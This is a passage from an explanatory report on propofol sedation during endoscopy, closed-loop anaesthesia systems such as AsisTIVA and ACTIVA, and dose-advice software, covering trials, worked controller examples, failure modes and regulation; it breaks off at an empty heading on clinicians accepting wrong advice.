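It is harder to tell how much each of the other safeguards helped, because most of these teams used several at once. Some have managed with fewer staff. NEJM Clinician describes 27,061 Swiss procedures in which the nurse who gave the propofol and watched the patient also assisted the endoscopist. Training varies too. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* covers 454 long operations to remove growths from the bowel lining. Gastroenterologists at that hospital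 qualified through a lecture by an anaesthesiologist and an assessment, with no minimum number of supervised cases, whereas the Sedasys course included simulated emergencies. However, the hospital had two staff members independent of the endoscopist give the drug and monitor the patient.

Sedasys let endoscopists use propofol within the terms of an FDA approval, which a protocol could not do. After 2016, Virginia Mason's nurses were giving the same drug to similar patients, but against the restriction on propofol's label.

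### Guidelines and current practice

In May 2026, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy was updating its 2018 guideline. As reproduced by Guideline Central, the guideline suggests propofol, directed by either an endoscopist or an anaesthesia professional, when it is expected to improve safety, comfort or the procedure itself. It rates the supporting evidence two out of four. Three other US societies for digestive and liver disease endorsed the guideline.

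The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) wrote its 2010 guideline on propofol given by non-anaesthesiologists with the European Society of Anaesthesiology and a society of endoscopy nurses. The 2015 update, *Non-anesthesiologist administration of propofol for gastrointestinal endoscopy*, by Dumonceau, Riphaus and colleagues, lists only the endoscopists' and nurses' societies. The review *Current Approaches to Sedation and Anesthesia in Endoscopy Units* reports that ESGE still allows trained nurses and other non-anaesthesiologists to give propofol in selected centres, and that anaesthesiologists still provide most sedation in Türkiye.

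Who gives propofol in each country depends on payment as well as medical opinion. Lin reports that nurses give it widely in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, while anaesthesia professionals give most of it in France, where anaesthesia carries a separate fee. In the United States, the share of Medicare patients who had propofol for routine outpatient endoscopy rose from 14 per cent in 2003 to 48 per cent in 2013, mostly from anaesthesia professionals. Propofol given by nurses remained rare there, and the University of Indiana stopped using it because of regulatory and legal obstacles.

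State rules are among those obstacles. When AORN's *RNs Pushing Propofol* appeared, giving propofol this way broke nursing law in 13 states, and SGNA, the US society of gastroenterology nurses, still tells nurses to check their state's rules. The American College of Gastroenterology asked the FDA in 2005 to reconsider the restrictive warning on propofol's label, according to the interview *Update on Endoscopist-Administered Propofol Sedation for Endoscopic Procedures*. The August 2022 label still contained that warning.

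In *Nurse-Led Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol for Endoscopy*, Tsai, Reti and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot in Calgary, Canada, with 83 patients who could not tolerate endoscopy on the usual drugs. Nurses gave propofol and an opioid by target-controlled infusion, using a pump that, unlike Sedasys, cannot react to the patient's breathing. They followed a protocol that the lead anaesthetist developed.

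### Should only anaesthesia professionals give propofol?

Those who would reserve propofol for anaesthesia professionals point to its narrow safety margin. In a pilot study at Baylor University Medical Center, most patients given propofol by nurses during endoscopy slipped into general anaesthesia, according to Philstar's *Nurse-administered propofol regularly puts patients at risk* (2006). A newspaper item is weak evidence, but the doses in Seattle make the concern plausible. A nurse who can handle moderate sedation may therefore face a patient who needs an anaesthesiologist's skills.

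The anaesthesiologist interviewed in *Recent Advances in Endoscopy Sedation* worries more about the provider's experience once propofol has run for over 15 minutes, because the drug accumulates. He also prefers anaesthesia professionals for elderly patients, who need less of the drug and have a narrower safety margin. A typical colonoscopy in Seattle lasted 22 minutes, so his concern about duration would apply to much of the routine work.

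Endoscopists reply that anaesthesia professionals add cost without any measured benefit for low-risk patients. Lin cites an estimated cost of $3.2 billion over ten years in the United States. He also points to studies in which patients of anaesthesia professionals had at least as many complications as other patients, though he accepts that the professionals may have treated sicker people. Lin had been a consultant to the makers of Sedasys. Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, concluded more cautiously that there is too little good evidence to say whether propofol is safer when an anaesthesiologist gives it.

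None of the studies that Lin cites, including one of 1.38 million procedures, assigned patients at random, so "no measured benefit" is accurate but weak. The worldwide series supports the endoscopists better, because it limits how large the benefit could be. It recorded four deaths in 646,080 procedures, or one in about 160,000. If an anaesthesia professional costs $600 a case, the low end of Carl Noback's range, and would have prevented all four deaths, each death prevented would cost about $97 million. If centres had missed nine deaths for every one they reported, the figure would still be almost $10 million. For healthy patients having a colonoscopy, that is a strong argument against requiring an anaesthesia professional at every bedside. The argument is weaker for having none in the building, because some of the teams in the series may have had such help nearby.

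The dispute now concerns patients in ASA class III. *Non-anesthesiologist-administered propofol sedation for gastrointestinal endoscopy in ASA III patients* (Bonura, Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes eight years of the practice in Italy. Popovici and colleagues cite recent data showing no more major adverse events in this class than in healthier patients. In the editorial *Non-anesthesiologist Administered Propofol Sedation in ASA III Patients* (2026), Wu, an anaesthesiologist, accepts the practice for classes I and II but calls its extension to class III controversial, because these patients have less physiological reserve. If their breathing falters, the team may have less time to act.

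## Closed-loop systems for general anaesthesia

At Virginia Mason, a nurse watched the patient and changed the pump's rate by hand. A closed-loop system does both automatically. Researchers have built such systems mainly for surgery under general anaesthesia, where patients usually have a breathing tube and a ventilator, so a pause in breathing is no longer an emergency. But a patient given too little drug may wake during the operation, possibly unable to move or speak because of a muscle relaxant, and too much drug may lower blood pressure. Sedasys could respond to trouble by giving less propofol, but during surgery that is not always safe.

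### How the loop works

The loop consists of a sensor, a controller and a pump. In most systems the sensor is a BIS monitor on the forehead and the controller is a computer program. The controller subtracts the BIS reading from the target to find the error, uses the error to calculate a new infusion rate, and sends that rate to the pump. After a short wait, often only seconds, it repeats these steps with a new reading.

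Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, describe an Italian system called ACTIVA that uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard method in engineering. In a simple version, with the error *e* equal to the target minus the BIS, the formula is:

rate = R − (Kp × *e* + Ki × S + Kd × D)

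R is the rate the patient was receiving before the disturbance. The proportional term, Kp × *e*, depends on the current error. In the integral term, S is the running total of past errors, each multiplied by how long it lasted. This term corrects a rate that is slightly but persistently wrong for the patient. In the derivative term, D is how fast the error is changing, which lets the controller reduce its correction when the BIS is already moving towards the target. Designers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd to set the weight of each term. The minus sign is needed because propofol lowers the BIS. When the BIS is above the target, the error is negative and the rate has to rise.

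Suppose an 80 kg patient is steady at the target BIS of 50 on 100 µg/kg/min of propofol, or 8 mg a minute. The surgeon makes an incision and the BIS jumps to 60. The controller recalculates once a minute, with Kp at 2, Ki at 0.5 and Kd at 1. These constants and the readings are invented.

| Minute | BIS | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | New rate (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
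| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | −10 | +20 | +5 | +10 | 135 |
| 2 | 56 | −6 | +12 | +8 | −4 | 116 |
| 3 | 49 | +1 | −2 | +7.5 | −7 | 98.5 |

At minute 1, all three terms raise the rate, and the patient gets 10.8 mg a minute. At minute 2, the BIS is still six points too high, but the controller cuts the rate because the BIS is falling. By minute 3, the BIS is just below the target. The integral term still adds 7.5 because the patient spent two minutes too lightly anaesthetised, but the other terms outweigh it.

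### Delay, overshoot and differences between patients

The main difficulty is that propofol takes time to reach its peak effect, and the monitor adds a further delay by averaging several seconds of brain activity before it shows a number. At minute 2 in the example, much of the extra drug from minute 1 had not yet taken effect.

A controller with larger constants might have responded to the incision by infusing 300 µg/kg/min until the BIS returned to 50. The drug already in the blood would then have lowered the BIS further, perhaps to 35, which is called overshoot. Because there is no reversal drug, the only remedy is to stop the pump and wait. If the controller then overreacts to the rising BIS, the patient swings between too deep and too light. Smaller constants prevent these swings but leave the patient too light for longer after each painful step.

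According to *Robotic Anesthesia*, the Indian closed-loop anaesthesia delivery system (CLADS) includes in its calculation the error, the time since the infusion began, the lag in averaging the BIS, and the time a new rate takes to change the drug's blood level and reach its peak effect. In a trial with 22 open-heart patients on CLADS and 22 under manual control, CLADS gave less propofol at the start, and its patients had fewer overshoots and less low blood pressure.

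A controller whose constants suit the average patient will overshoot in people who are sensitive to propofol and respond too slowly in those who need more. The integral term gradually corrects for this. A system can correct sooner if it estimates each patient's response, as the Japanese system AsisTIVA does.

### What the main systems control

Propofol is the easiest of the three usual drugs to automate, because the BIS responds to it. A muscle relaxant is also fairly simple, because a device can send four small electric pulses to a nerve (a "train of four") and count the twitches. The opioid is the hardest because, as Schiavo and colleagues note, there is no reliable numerical measure of pain relief in an unconscious patient. Designers have dealt with this in different ways.

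Some systems, such as CLADS, control only propofol and leave the opioid to the clinician. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a Chinese trial with 119 children, tested another. That system adjusted the propofol infusion more often than anaesthesiologists did and kept the children's BIS between 40 and 60 for more of the time.

The French dual-loop system doses both propofol and the opioid remifentanil from the BIS, and rules in the controller set the balance between the two drugs. In the Canadian iControl-RP, the clinician can choose a baseline rate of remifentanil. ACTIVA gives the two drugs in a ratio that the anaesthesiologist can see and change during surgery. A ratio is easy to understand, but it ties the opioid to the BIS. If the BIS falls, the patient gets less of both drugs, even if the surgery is just as painful.

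McSleepy, which Thomas Hemmerling's group developed at McGill University in Montreal, doses all three drugs. It estimates pain indirectly from heart rate and blood pressure, which rise when an anaesthetised patient responds to surgery. Bleeding, heart drugs and the patient's illnesses also affect these readings.

Schiavo and colleagues compare ACTIVA with earlier trials of two of these systems. The figures are medians.

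| | ACTIVA | Dual loop | iControl-RP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 83 | 75 |
| Minutes to reach anaesthesia | 1.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Propofol used to get there (mg/kg) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Share of time at 40 to 60 | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| Share of time below 40 (too deep) | 16% | 12% | 8% |

They conclude that ACTIVA compares favourably. It was faster at the start, when it also gave more propofol, but afterwards its patients spent less time in the target range and more time too deeply anaesthetised. The comparison is weak because the figures come from three separate studies, iControl-RP uses a different brain index, and all the ACTIVA patients were having planned plastic surgery. The ACTIVA study also had no manual-control group.

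### How the Japanese system calculates three doses

AsisTIVA, which the University of Fukui developed with the manufacturer Nihon Kohden, controls propofol using a curve fitted to each patient's response rather than a PID formula. From the start of the infusion, it pairs each BIS reading with an estimate of the propofol concentration in the brain. It fits an S-shaped curve to these pairs, uses the curve to find the concentration at which the patient's BIS should be 45, and adjusts the pump to reach that concentration. It updates the curve as new readings arrive.

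Remifentanil and propofol strengthen each other, so the more remifentanil a patient has, the less propofol is needed to hold the BIS at 45. Each further increase in remifentanil reduces the propofol needed by a smaller amount. The software models this with the curve *y* = *b* + *c*/(*x* − *a*), where *x* is the remifentanil concentration and *y* the propofol concentration. It sets the remifentanil target at the point where only a fifth of a defined possible reduction in propofol remains.

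Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 0, *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.64. The curve's slope is −1 at the reference point, where remifentanil is 0.8 nanograms per millilitre and propofol is 2.8 micrograms per millilitre. Propofol cannot fall below 2 however much opioid the patient gets, so the largest possible saving from there is 0.8. At a remifentanil concentration of 4, only a fifth of that saving, 0.16, is left. Doubling the opioid to 8 would save only another 0.08 micrograms of propofol per millilitre, so the software stops at 4.

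This is an ingenious way to compensate for the lack of a pain monitor. It finds the dose beyond which more opioid barely affects the BIS and assumes, without measuring pain, that this dose also relieves pain well enough.

### The two Japanese trials

The developers first compared an earlier version with manual control in 56 patients, 28 in each group. The machine kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all within limits for 73.2 per cent of the operation, and anaesthesiologists did so for 59.9 per cent. *Summary of "Safety and efficacy of an automated anesthesia delivery system"* (Huang, 2023) reports no device failures or serious adverse events, and no significant difference in delirium, shivering or nausea.

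The larger trial, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, ran at five hospitals from March to September 2020. It enrolled adults in ASA classes I to III and excluded heart and blood vessel surgery, pregnancy, and operations with an epidural or nerve block. The investigators randomly assigned 123 patients, of whom 120 had surgery in the trial and 119 entered the main analysis. Both trials tested non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method was no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. In the larger trial, the margin was 5 percentage points. The investigators say they chose this design to avoid causing anxiety among anaesthesiologists, some of whom feared for their jobs.

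| Share of operating time within limits | Machine | Anaesthesiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation (BIS 35 to 55) | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain relief | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| Sedation and pain relief together | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| All three together | 87.2% | 65.2% |

The machine easily met the criterion for non-inferiority, with an overall advantage of 22 percentage points and a lower confidence limit of almost 16. The investigators suggest that the result also shows superiority.

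Most of that advantage comes from muscle relaxation, however, and without it the gap is about 6 points. The trial counted relaxation as adequate only when the patient gave exactly one twitch out of four, so an anaesthesiologist who let a patient reach two twitches during a quiet stage of the operation scored lower. The investigators write that muscle relaxation matters less than the other two components and that many operations do not need a constant level. Pain relief was nearly perfect in both groups, but the trial defined inadequate relief as a sudden rise of 20 per cent in blood pressure and heart rate, which is a crude test.

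Patients in the machine group woke 9.4 minutes after the propofol stopped, compared with 8.4 minutes for those managed by an anaesthesiologist, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adverse events affected 90 per cent of the machine group and everyone in the manual group (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence about the machine's safety, because the most common event by far was pain from the operation. None of the events was serious. Two patients in the machine group had delirium and none in the manual group did, but these numbers are too small to show whether the risk differed.

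### Seventeen trials together

A meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* combined 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients. According to Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, closed loops increased the main outcome, the share of time that the BIS stayed within 10 points of its target, by 17.6 per cent. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* equates this to about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation, and adds that time with a BIS below 40 fell by 17.2 per cent. Time above 60, where a patient may be close to waking, did not differ.

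Doctors removed the breathing tube an average of 1.7 minutes sooner after closed-loop anaesthesia. The two groups needed similar treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They also received similar amounts of propofol, which is slightly surprising because the closed-loop patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised. The machines may have timed the doses better.

Clinicians have good reason to err towards deeper anaesthesia, because a patient remembering an operation is a serious failure that is likely to become widely known, while half an hour at a BIS of 35 usually goes unnoticed. A controller set to a target of 50 does not have this bias, which probably explains much of the difference in deep anaesthesia.

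Felippe and colleagues conclude that closed loops have a "superior safety profile" in controlling depth. Their results support better control of the BIS, but the BIS is an index, not a patient outcome. The machines' only task was to keep the BIS near a target, and the main outcome measured how well they did it. An anaesthesiologist, by contrast, may let the BIS drift on purpose because the blood pressure is low or the surgeon is about to finish.

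Evidence is limited on waking during surgery, delirium, complications and death, the outcomes that matter to patients. If the 1,898 patients were divided evenly, about 950 had closed-loop anaesthesia. Even if none of them woke during surgery, the true rate of waking could be as high as about 1 in 300.

*Effects of EEG-guided anesthetic depth monitoring on delirium incidence* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials in which clinicians used brain monitoring to guide the dose. It found no significant reduction in delirium among older patients, although lighter anaesthesia might be expected to reduce it. A machine might still do better by following the monitor more closely than people do. The website GlobalRPH reports a difference in cognitive results one week after closed-loop anaesthesia (p = 0.033), but this finding needs to be replicated.

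Results for blood pressure and heart rate are a little closer to what patients care about. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems* combined 20 studies with 1,402 people. Blood pressure stayed in range 88.2 per cent of the time with closed loops and 85.1 per cent under manual control, a difference of less than four minutes in a two-hour operation. Heart rate stayed in range 90.9 per cent of the time with closed loops and 86.6 per cent under manual control.

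The quality of the trials also limits the evidence. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann) reviewed randomised trials published up to November 2022 and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. It found that recovery was about 1.3 minutes faster after closed-loop propofol, close to the newer estimate. The 2026 figures are more precise, but pooling trials cannot correct for clinicians knowing which patients have the machine.

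### When the reading is wrong

A closed loop depends entirely on its measurements, which are hard to make reliably in an operating room. BIS monitors filter out some of the interference from electric scalpels and rate the quality of the remaining signal. The twitch monitor in the larger Japanese trial had no such filter, and the investigators attribute some of the system's poor control of muscle relaxation to electrical noise and the surgeons' movements.

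Tension in the forehead muscles can also raise the BIS, because the muscles' electrical activity overlaps with the brain's. A simple controller would then give more propofol to a patient who was already adequately anaesthetised. Muscle relaxants reduce this problem, which is one reason a closed-loop system may behave differently in patients who do not receive them.

A disconnected drip line creates a more dangerous error. The pump keeps running but the propofol spills onto the floor, and the controller raises the rate as the anaesthesia lightens. With the constants in the earlier example, five minutes at a BIS of 70 would bring the rate to 190 µg/kg/min, of which 50 comes from the integral term. After someone reconnects the line and the BIS returns to 50, the integral term would still hold the rate at 150, and cancelling the excess would take 20 minutes at a BIS of 45. Engineers call this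 windup and prevent it by capping the integral term. The cap protects the patient from an overdose after reconnection, but only a person who finds the loose line can prevent the patient from waking. The pump's pressure alarm detects a blocked line much better than an open one.

Sudden bleeding can have the opposite effect on the controller. With less blood in circulation, the same infusion produces a higher concentration of propofol, and poor blood flow to the brain can itself lower the BIS. The controller appropriately reduces the propofol, which may bring the BIS back to 50 and make the display look normal while the patient is losing blood.

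Closed-loop systems handle pain least well, which also makes opioid dosing hard to automate. The BIS may not change until a painful step has already roused the patient, whereas an anaesthesiologist can ask the surgeon what comes next. AsisTIVA partly compensates by giving more remifentanil than anaesthesiologists typically do. It also raises the infusion rate at the first incision and gives a quick extra dose if its estimate of the opioid requirement jumps.

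Some errors don't involve a sensor. In the larger trial, one patient in the machine group was excluded from the main analysis because staff had swapped the pumps for remifentanil and rocuronium, the muscle relaxant, according to the Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022). Any controller would have been adjusting the wrong drug. Someone evidently found the mistake before the breathing tube went in.

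### When the signal disappears

If the BIS signal is lost, a machine can keep the infusion at its last rate, use a model of the drug to set the rate, or stop the infusion and alert a clinician. Stopping suited Sedasys, but during surgery it can leave a paralysed patient awake.

When the signal is poor, AsisTIVA switches to target-controlled infusion and gradually increases the propofol target. It never sets the target below 1.4 micrograms per millilitre, or 1.0 in patients aged 80 and over. Both rules are meant to prevent waking, but they carry some risk of deep anaesthesia. Deep anaesthesia occurred in one trial patient, whose BIS was often below 35 even though the machine had reduced propofol to the permitted minimum.

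If the software completely loses contact with a monitor or pump, it displays a warning. The anaesthesiologist then stops automatic control and sets the pumps by hand, using the readings on the monitors' own screens. If the anaesthesiologist switches propofol to manual control, any automatic opioid dosing has to stop too, because the software calculates one drug's dose from the other's. Automatic dosing of the muscle relaxant can continue because it has its own loop.

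Schiavo and colleagues leave the technical details of ACTIVA to earlier papers, but they mention that suspending automatic control after the last stitch also stopped both infusions. If suspending it during an operation does the same, the anaesthesiologist would have to set new rates at once.

GE Healthcare's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019) describes a real failure of this kind in a machine for inhaled anaesthetics. In rare cases, its automatic mode, Et Control, could switch itself off while staff had paused the gas. The machine then delivered 10 litres of fresh gas a minute with no anaesthetic in it, which quickly washed out the anaesthetic already in the patient. A trial of how well the machine holds a target would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because it lay in what the machine did after automatic control ended.

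### Who stayed in the room

In the larger Japanese trial, an anaesthesiologist watched the patient continually while the machine ran. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, these doctors had trained on the equipment and could give intravenous anaesthesia independently. In trials where the machine controlled only propofol, a clinician still had to manage the opioid. The good safety results therefore apply to a machine and a clinician working together. The Japanese trials did not test one anaesthesiologist covering several machines or supervising from a distance.

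The clinician also still does most of the job, which includes assessing the patient, choosing the target, placing the breathing tube, managing the ventilator, replacing blood and fluids, and dealing with faults. The Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED), which funded the Japanese system, notes that doctors still control blood pressure and fluids by hand, and it is now supporting work to automate both.

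The reviewers at Japan's device agency thought the software "unlikely to shorten the working hours of anesthesiologists", because an anaesthesiologist has to supervise it. Nihon Kohden had pointed to a shortage of anaesthesiologists in Japan, which has about 11,700 for 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year, or roughly 200 each. The reviewers accepted that the software could take over some tasks and perhaps reduce mistakes, though the trial had not shown a reduction in mistakes.

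The reviewers also worried that the company's proposed name, "Robotic Anesthesia Software", might suggest that a robot could replace the doctor. The name became "Syringe Pump Control Software for Robotic Anesthesia", and a ministry committee then dropped the word "Robotic" and settled on "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

### What is approved and on sale

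The ministry's committee backed approval in August 2022, and Nihon Kohden put AsisTIVA on sale in July 2023. Only anaesthesiologists trained on the system may use it, and they must follow their professional society's guidelines. The approval excludes patients in ASA class IV or above, pregnant women, heart and blood vessel surgery, and operations in which doctors cool the patient. It allows patients with nerve blocks, whom the trial had excluded, if the instructions make this clear.

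Use of AsisTIVA has grown slowly. *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) lists three university hospitals certified to use it: Fukui, Tokushima and Tohoku. Tokushima University's announcement of the system's introduction, *全静脈麻酔支援システム(AsisTIVA)の導入* (2025), reports more than 200 operations since April 2024. The university describes the system as artificial intelligence, though the published method consists of drug models and fitted curves.

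Kawanishi and colleagues call AsisTIVA the only automated programme of its kind to have become commercially viable. A Chinese company, Veryark, designed a closed-loop propofol pump much earlier. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of the pump in 180 patients at three hospitals. The trial does not show that hospitals could buy the pump, so Kawanishi and colleagues may still be right. A hospital in New Delhi has registered a trial of a closed-loop propofol system with a planned 150 patients in ASA classes I and II, according to FindATrial's *Automated delivery of anesthesia using a closed-loop system*.

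Automatic control of inhaled anaesthetics is far more widespread. GE Healthcare released Et Control in Europe in 2010, and hospitals in more than 100 countries were using it by 2022, according to Brusco (2022). The clinician sets target concentrations for oxygen and anaesthetic in the gas at the end of each breath out, and the machine measures both and adjusts the fresh gas to maintain them. Because the closed loop controls the drug's concentration rather than the brain's response, a patient may wake if the chosen concentration is too low for them, even when the machine maintains it accurately.

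That narrower task was probably easier to approve. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2022) for Et Control records approval on 17 March 2022, with no advisory panel. The FDA's approval letter (2022) describes "multiple, limited adjustments" that help clinicians hold the targets they set. At the time, GE Healthcare (2022) said it was the only manufacturer with US approval for such a system. No closed-loop propofol system for general anaesthesia appears to have FDA approval.

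A company developing a closed-loop anaesthesia system would start from the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The guidance covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from measurements of the patient's body, including insulin pumps, ventilators and machines that dose an anaesthetic from brain signals. It explains what manufacturers should consider when designing and testing the controller, the sensors and the user's screen. It lists hazards of automation, including flawed algorithms, machines whose workings the user cannot see, and automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine without checking. The guidance is not binding. It gives no specific advice on controllers that use machine learning, and manufacturers of these should consult the agency individually.

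Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare had issued its own criteria two years earlier, in *次世代医療機器評価指標の公表について* (2021), a notice on evaluating new kinds of medical device. It also has no legal force. It appeared that June, three months before Nihon Kohden applied for approval.

The Japanese regulator also required a follow-up study of AsisTIVA, because only two of the trial patients on the machine had been in ASA class III. The study is to include 150 patients, half of them in class III, at two hospitals over four years and eight months. The planners based its size on the trial, in which 3 of 60 patients had an adverse event that the machine might have caused. At that rate, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such event among 59 patients, and the planners added more patients to allow for dropouts. The study is large enough to detect common problems in sicker patients,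 but not rare, serious ones. If a particular complication affected none of the 150 patients, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 50.

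## Software that recommends anaesthetic doses

Dose-advice software uses much the same measurements as a closed-loop system, but it shows its recommendation on a screen instead of sending it to the pump. If the BIS rose to 62 near the end of an operation, a closed-loop system would give more propofol, while dose-advice software would only recommend it. The anaesthesiologist might decline because the surgeon is about to finish, or because tension in the forehead muscles has probably raised the reading.

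This safeguard fails if the clinician accepts bad advice or rejects good advice. Safety therefore depends on the clinician's judgement as well as the software's accuracy, but researchers have mostly studied the software. Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Transaction*, argue that the field has largely overlooked how anaesthesia providers decide, during a case, what to do with a program's output.

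### The Shanghai system

ZW-AA-001, from Shanghai Ruiyiwei Medical Technology, recommends dose changes for propofol and for drugs that control blood pressure and heart rate. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management*. Its inputs include blood pressure, heart rate, BIS and the patient's age and weight. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, calculates the propofol rate. Fuzzy control handles safety limits. It can treat a reading as partly low, so the response strengthens gradually as the reading worsens.

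The software aims for a BIS of 40 to 60, a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) of 90 to 110 and a heart rate of 55 to 80 beats a minute. It follows fixed rules for the other drugs. It recommends esmolol, which slows the heart, when the heart rate is 90 or more, and atropine, which speeds it up, when the rate is 45 or less. It generally recommends urapidil, which lowers blood pressure, when systolic pressure rises above 130.

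Chen, Xue and colleagues ran the software on the records of 1,008 adults who had non-cardiac surgery at six Chinese hospitals in 2024. They compared its recommendations with what the anaesthesiologists had done, and counted a match when the two fell within the same five-minute window. Nobody saw the recommendations during surgery, so they did not affect any patient's dose.

In the table, agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of occasions when either the doctor or the software acted. Some of the match counts were calculated from the study's totals.

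| Drug | Doctors' changes or doses | Software's recommendations | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 5,996 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 91.1% |
| Urapidil (lowers blood pressure) | 460 | 1,509 | 452 | 29.8% |
| Ephedrine (raises blood pressure) | 132 | 481 | 91 | 17.4% |
| Atropine (speeds the heart) | 99 | 172 | 49 | 22.1% |
| Esmolol (slows the heart) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 71.4% |
| All five | 6,694 | 7,630 | 6,060 | 73.3% |

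The overall figure of 73.3 per cent depends heavily on propofol. Without it, agreement falls to 26.3 per cent.

Even the propofol figure overstates agreement, because it counts a match when both changed the rate at about the same time, even in opposite directions. In 1,717 of the 5,463 matches (31 per cent), one change was an increase and the other a decrease. The direction was the same in 68.6 per cent of matches, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. If opposite changes count as disagreements, overall agreement drops from 73 to about 53 per cent.

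Every propofol recommendation the software made coincided with a doctor's change, which is also odd, since the software supposedly ran independently. The researchers may have counted its propofol advice only around the doctors' own changes. If so, the 91 per cent leaves out every time the software would have changed the dose but the doctor did not.

The software's propofol recommendations typically came 77.5 seconds before the doctor changed the dose. In practice the lead would be shorter, because someone has to read the advice, think about it and adjust the pump.

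### Why agreement does not show who was right

The software and the doctor may agree and both be wrong. Both rely on the BIS, so a falsely high reading could lead both to give more propofol. The developers also built expert anaesthesiologists' knowledge into the system, so it may share their habits.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The software recommended urapidil on 452 of the 460 occasions when doctors gave it, so nearly all the disagreement comes from 1,057 recommendations for doses that doctors did not give. The records don't show whether, for example, a doctor accepted a systolic pressure of 135 because the patient's was normally higher or didn't notice it. Repeated recommendations may also inflate the count, because a patient who never received the drug could stay above the pressure limit and trigger the same advice again.

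Chen, Xue and colleagues suggest that their measure may have penalised the software for following guidelines more strictly than doctors do. That is possible, but the software's rule for ephedrine is looser than the guideline they cite, which calls for a mean arterial pressure above 65. If the systolic pressure is at least 80, it doesn't recommend ephedrine until the mean falls below 60.

The researchers chose not to have independent experts review the disagreements, to avoid judging decisions with hindsight. They accept that agreement does not establish safety. One of them is the legal representative of the company that holds the patent.

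The study has no patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether following the advice would have kept the BIS or blood pressure in range for longer, or caused fewer complications. A small randomised trial planned in Beijing should answer part of that question. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia (RL-PRAIS PoC)* describes a different program, which will recommend doses of propofol and remifentanil to anaesthesiologists, who can ignore them. The main outcome is the share of time with a BIS of 40 to 60, and the trial will also record low blood pressure and recovery times. With 40 patients, it could detect a large improvement in control but not a rare harm. Its entry lists it as not yet enrolling.

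### A co-pilot for pain control

SEASCAPE, a system under study at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, guides dosing of the opioid, the drug that is hardest to automate. It estimates how strongly the body is responding to surgery from heart and blood pressure readings, brain activity, muscle relaxation and indices of pain relief, and then suggests changes to the remifentanil dose.

In March 2026, the trial directory Decentrialz listed the study as recruiting, with 150 participants at two sites. The researchers will first collect data from 30 patients, then from 100 more under different anaesthetic techniques. Twenty anaesthesiologists will then try the system and comment on its usability. Because the study is observational and the suggestions will not alter patients' care, it can test whether the estimates are plausible and the screen is clear, but not whether the advice improves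 pain control.

### Telling the anaesthetist where the endoscope is

Software can also help with dosing without recommending a dose. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested ENDOANGEL in Wuhan, China (*Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system*, 2022). The software recognises which part of the gut the endoscope's camera is showing and times the examination, but it doesn't measure sedation. It was meant to show anaesthetists how much of the examination remained, so that they could time propofol better and avoid a top-up just before the end.

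The researchers randomly assigned patients to an anaesthetist who could see the display or one who could not, and analysed data from 154 patients. Adverse events occurred during the procedure in 14 of the 76 patients whose anaesthetist could see the display (18 per cent) and 27 of the 78 whose anaesthetist could not (35 per cent). Patients in the display group also opened their eyes sooner, after an average of 2.7 minutes instead of 4.7, although the total propofol dose did not differ significantly.

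Most of the difference in adverse events came from choking coughs, with 4 in the display group and 14 in the other. One patient moved in the display group and 5 in the other. The remaining events totalled 9 with the display and 8 without, including one case of low oxygen in each group. The display may have made sedation smoother, but the trial gives no evidence that it prevented dangerous events, which were too rare to compare. The anaesthetists also knew which patients had the display, which could have affected how carefully they worked.

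Xu and colleagues argue that machines that give propofol automatically carry a risk of overdose and that reminders are safer. They cite the Sedasys trial, but Sedasys could not raise the infusion rate by itself, and their own trial did not compare reminders with any automatic machine. Their result better supports a narrower claim, that a display showing how much of the examination remains may help with timing.

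### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

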